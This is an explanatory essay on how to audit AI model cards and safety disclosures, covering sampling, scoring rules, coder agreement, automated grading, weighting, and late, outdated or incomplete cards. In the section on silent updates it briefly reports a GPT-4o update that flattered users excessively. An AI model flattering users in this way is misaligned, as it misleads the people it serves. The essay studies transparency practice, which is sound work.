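An auditor who samples models by popularity may end up measuring a few developers' habits. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 96 of the 500 models (19.2%) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient*. If Alibaba added a sentence about bias to all 96 cards, the share of cards that mention bias could rise by 19 percentage points, even though only one company had changed its practice. The auditor should therefore report results per developer as well as per model.

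Hand-picked samples can make documentation look better than it usually is. Puhlfürß and colleagues drew five of their ten cards at random from 22 that earlier researchers had praised, and the other five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards should be better than most, but the five together met only 13 of the 43 requirements. Ten cards are also too few to establish how rare a disclosure is. Even if no card in a random sample of ten covers a subject, up to 26% of all cards might cover it, at 95% confidence.

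That count of 13 is also generous, because one card out of five was enough for a requirement to count. Only one of the ten cards reported on audits, for example. But some requirements hardly apply to some models. One of the trending models turns text into numbers for use in search engines, so its card has little reason to explain how users learn that they are talking to an AI. An auditor should give such cases a "not applicable" code, like the one Staufer and colleagues had, and leave them out of the total.

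### Fixing the documents and the date

The auditor then decides which documents count. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* reports that 21.2% of the models it examined had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the study did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would have raised the figure to 40.4%. An audit should give both figures, because the lower one reflects what someone who downloads a Qwen model will probably see and the higher one includes policies published elsewhere.

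The date of the audit matters as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card on 1 April 2025, a week after its release. By late April it had a short one, and by June the fuller version that the STREAM researchers later scored. An auditor should choose a cut-off date in advance and save a copy of every page, because developers overwrite old versions. Staufer and colleagues set their cut-off at 31 December 2025 and archived every web page they linked to.

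### One card, three scores

Scoring rules come next, and this invented card shows how much depends on them:

The Larkspur 2 model card lists strong capabilities in chemistry, mathematics and coding, and states that the model runs in any standard cloud environment. Its safety evaluation section states only that the developer tested the model carefully before release and was satisfied with the results. The bias section states that the model may reflect bias in its training data. The release notes describe a test in which the developer sent the model 400 requests for help breaking into other people's email accounts, and it gave usable help 12 times. Two engineers graded each answer independently. The developer did not test requests spread over several messages.

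The table scores the card on four topics. The keywords come from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient*, whose list is based on a US government risk framework. The section rule checks whether the card has a heading for the topic. The content rule uses Reuel and colleagues' scale: 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly.

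| Topic | Keyword | Section heading | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and other weapons | Present ("capabilities", "chemistry") | Absent | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | Present ("capabilities") | Absent | 2 |
| Environmental impact | Present ("environment") | Absent | 0 |
| Bias | Present ("bias") | Present | 1 |
| Topics covered | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 with a score of 2 or more |

The keyword rule gives the card full marks, mostly because of incidental word matches. "Capabilities" is on the list for both weapons and information security, so a card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts as covering both. The list also has "availability" under information security and "synthetic" under abusive content. The study's counts of 288 cards for information security and 256 for weapons may therefore be much too high. The rule also fails to match the one useful passage to cybersecurity,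 because "breaking into email accounts" contains none of the keywords. The card counts as covering cybersecurity only because of the advertising in its first line.

The section rule and the content rule each give Larkspur 2 one point out of four, but for different topics. The section rule counts bias, which has a heading with almost nothing under it, while the content rule counts the cybersecurity test, which is under "Release notes", where a search of headings won't find it. Adding a row for "safety evaluation" to the section rule would give Larkspur 2 another point for a section that contains no facts. Searching by heading is unreliable for real cards too. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documents it examined, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation.

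Keyword searches can still help find passages a person should read, and section counts can show whether developers follow a template. But measuring what a card discloses requires someone to apply a content rule.

### Coding the cards and checking agreement

Content rules require judgement. One coder might give Larkspur's cybersecurity test a 2 because the card doesn't explain where the requests came from or what "usable" means. Another could defend a 3 because the card gives the sample size, the graders and a limitation. The auditor should therefore have two people independently score at least a sample of the cards.

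Sixteen volunteers scored the reports for Reuel and colleagues, and two of them independently scored each of 390 items. They chose exactly the same score for 85.4% of these and were within one point of each other for 96.2%. As with the FMTI, simple agreement flatters the scorers when most answers are zero, so the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

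The version of alpha used here treats a three-point gap between coders' scores as more serious than a one-point gap. Alpha was 0.75 for release reports, which means that the coders disagreed about a quarter as much as they would have by chance. It was 0.83 for later evaluations. These values are good enough to compare topics across 186 reports, but a small difference between two developers with a few reports each could easily result from disagreement between coders.

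The other studies offer less evidence of reliability. Puhlfürß and colleagues published no agreement figure, and one person did most of the coding in each round. In the agent index, a second person reviewed every entry, and the two resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (under 3%). However, a reviewer who has seen the first answer is more likely to agree with it than someone who starts from a blank form.

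### What automated scoring can do

Finding everything a developer has published about a model may take a person hours. *AI Transparency Atlas* automated the work with a program that searched the web for each item on a checklist and passed the results to three language models. The models labelled the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label became the score. This cost less than $3 for 50 models, which is cheap enough to repeat every week.

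A majority vote helps only if the graders make different mistakes. If each of three graders has a 20% chance of error on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 20% of the time. Here, all three graders read the same search results. When the search misses a system card, all three may report that the information is absent, and the vote can't correct the error. With three possible labels, the graders can also give three different answers, and the published method has no rule for that case.

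*AI Transparency Atlas* reports no comparison with human coders, so the accuracy of its scores is unknown. When the FMTI team used its own AI agent, the agent and people each found information that the other missed, which suggests using both. A program can search widely and flag changes, and people can check every "absent" label that would affect a published conclusion. They should also check a random sample of the other labels, because the program may give credit for a confident sentence with no content.

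### How weights change the result

A total score needs a weight for each item. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 25% of its points to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, so that safety counts for more than technical specifications. The scoring table has 36 items, although the text describes 23, and 14 of the 36 belong to those two groups. Equal weights would already give the two groups 39% of the total, so the chosen weights raise their share only slightly, to 45%.

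The weights have a larger effect on the study's list of the worst gaps, which ranks items by the total points lost across all 50 models. Models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, so the maximum loss for each is 200, and models lost 74% of the points available for deception. Red-teaming results are worth only one point per model, so even if no model had public results, the total loss would be 50 points and the gap would look minor. An auditor should publish the share of models with no information on each item before applying any weights.

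### Missing and late cards

An audit of model cards can mislead readers if it leaves out models that have no card without saying so. Suppose an auditor examines 20 models, 15 of which have cards, and 9 of the cards report tests for bias. The rate is 60% of cards but 45% of models. If three of the developers whose cards had no bias tests stop publishing cards the next year, the rate among cards rises to 75%, although nobody has disclosed anything new. The auditor should therefore report the share of models that have a card, the share of those cards that cover the topic, and the share of all models that have a card covering it.

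Missing cards are rare among popular open models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found a card of some kind for 498 of the 500 models it examined. The best-known disclosure failures of 2025 involved large developers that sell access to their models.

| Model | Announced release | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |
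| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Less than a month |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | September 2026 | Less than a month |

Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither reason helps someone who was already using the model. An auditor should count the delay from the first day outsiders could use the model, whatever the developer called that stage, and record the developer's reason separately.

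The 2026 cases look better. OpenAI published cards for both the June preview and the July release of GPT-5.6. But checking that a card and a release share the same month is a weak test, because a delay like Gemini's could fit inside a single month. An auditor needs the exact day, and an archived copy is better evidence of it than the date printed on the card, which may be that of the latest revision. California now requires a report by the day of deployment for the largest models, which gives developers a stronger reason to publish on time. Most open-weight models fall below the law's computing threshold, and some popular image and video generators, such as Midjourney, still had no public card in 2026.

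A late card can also distort a study of other gaps. Reuel and colleagues grouped the material that accompanied each launch, so if a coder treated Grok 4's card as a later document, xAI would have received no credit for it in the count of release reports. That may partly explain xAI's zero, though the difference in topics probably matters more.

### Outdated cards and silent updates

A card published on time can become wrong if the developer later changes the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without an announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In November, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users for two weeks before announcing the model. During those weeks the only published card described an older model, so the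 table's "None" for Grok 4.1 is correct only if counted from the announcement.

*AI Transparency Atlas* claims that developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model. This is plausible, but the study took a single snapshot of each model, so it did not measure how often documentation was updated. The method of Reuel and colleagues can't detect the problem either, because they treated a new version as a separate release only if it had its own release materials, and a silent update has none.

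An auditor can identify outdated cards by comparing when the model and its card were last changed. For open-weight models, the platform often records when someone replaced the files. For a model behind a company's website, outsiders may have to detect changes by sending the model the same questions at regular intervals. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests in March and 160 of the same 200 in April. The refusal rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points if the two runs are independent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The test can't show whether the developer retrained the model, changed its standing instructions or adjusted a filter, but any of these could make the card's figures obsolete.

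Anyone can train an open-weight model further and publish the result with the original card attached. A little extra training can weaken a model's refusals, so the original test results may no longer apply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* proposes that whoever publishes a modified version should repeat the safety tests and mark which parts of the old card are still valid. An auditor who finds identical text in several models' cards should score it once, for the model that the developer tested.

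### Which topics developers leave out

The data of Reuel and colleagues give the clearest comparison between topics, because the same rules apply to all 186 release reports.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% |
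| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

The reports date from 2018 to 2025, so these rates mix old and new practice. Disclosure has become worse on some topics. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. These companies had already reported on these topics, so a lack of suitable methods doesn't explain why they now disclose less.

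The agent index has a similar gap in safety information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 56% of its safety fields. The index had 227 blank fields in total, which leaves only 92 blanks among the other 1,110 fields, or about 8%. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability test scores, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Developers also favored capability results in the FMTI and STREAM comparisons.

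Outside researchers fill some of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues collected 248 post-release evaluations, most of them by outsiders, and gave outsiders' work an average of 2.64 out of 3 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. This comparison is unfair to developers, because they received a zero for every topic they left out, while outside evaluations were scored only on topics they covered. Leaving out the zeros would raise the developers' average to roughly 1.8, still well below the outsiders'. But outsiders had produced no evaluations of the working conditions of labellers and moderators, because only the company knows whom it hired and on what terms.

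### Which developers leave out the most

No developer is the most open on every subject. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety fields, and Anthropic was among the leaders in *AI Transparency Atlas*. But the company averaged only 0.51 out of 3 on the social topics, with zero for environmental costs. Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental costs but received only one of the FMTI's ten points for risks and mitigations.

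The share of fields missing safety information varied by type of agent, from 44% for chat products to 60% for browser agents and 66% for business automation platforms. Many of the business platforms run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for instance, disclosed that an outside firm had tested its Breeze agents for security flaws, but not how the firm did so or what it found. A system card for the underlying model doesn't fill this gap, because the tests it reports may not cover the tools and permissions that the platform adds.

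More popular models don't seem to have better cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety keyword counts, while cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another. The download result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the counts are noisy and all 500 models were already popular. The resemblance suggests that a company's habits and templates largely determine what its cards contain, so persuading one large developer to change its template could improve dozens of cards.

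### Scattered information or silence?

A blank in an audit can mean that the information is somewhere else, that the developer has it but hasn't published it, or that nobody ran the test. Staufer and colleagues made part of this distinction by writing "none found" when they found nothing public and "none" when they could confirm that something didn't exist. An audit can go further by searching in stages and recording where each answer turned up:

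1. in the card itself
2. in a document that the card links to
3. elsewhere on the developer's public pages
4. in the developer's reply to a direct question
5. nowhere, or only as a confirmed "no"

Information found at the second or third stage is scattered. If it turns up only at the fourth, the developer had kept it private.

Some gaps clearly arise because disclosures are scattered across different places, especially for policies and technical specifications. Alibaba's missing usage policy was on its website, and the FMTI's agent found material on company sites that would otherwise have counted as undisclosed. Scattering explains missing safety results much less well. Staufer and colleagues searched documentation, websites, papers and governance documents, tried demonstrations where they could, and gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded in some way,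 and the developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. Even if a third of the blank safety fields had answers the team missed, 38% of the safety fields would still be blank, compared with 8% of the others.

Interviews also suggest that some of the gaps are deliberate. Reuel and colleagues spoke to ten people at companies and non-profits that build models. One said that evaluations of social impact run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that energy use had become a sensitive subject and that companies preferred to report nothing rather than look bad. A third blamed the gaps on a lack of good methods for evaluating most of the topics, which is more convincing for privacy and labour than for energy. Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, but they make it seem unlikely that most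 of the missing results were simply reported in another document.

These findings don't show how often developers skip tests altogether, since a company may run a test without publishing the result. The cards don't provide this information either. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for reports stating that the developer had not carried out an evaluation, but none of the reports they scored contained such a statement.
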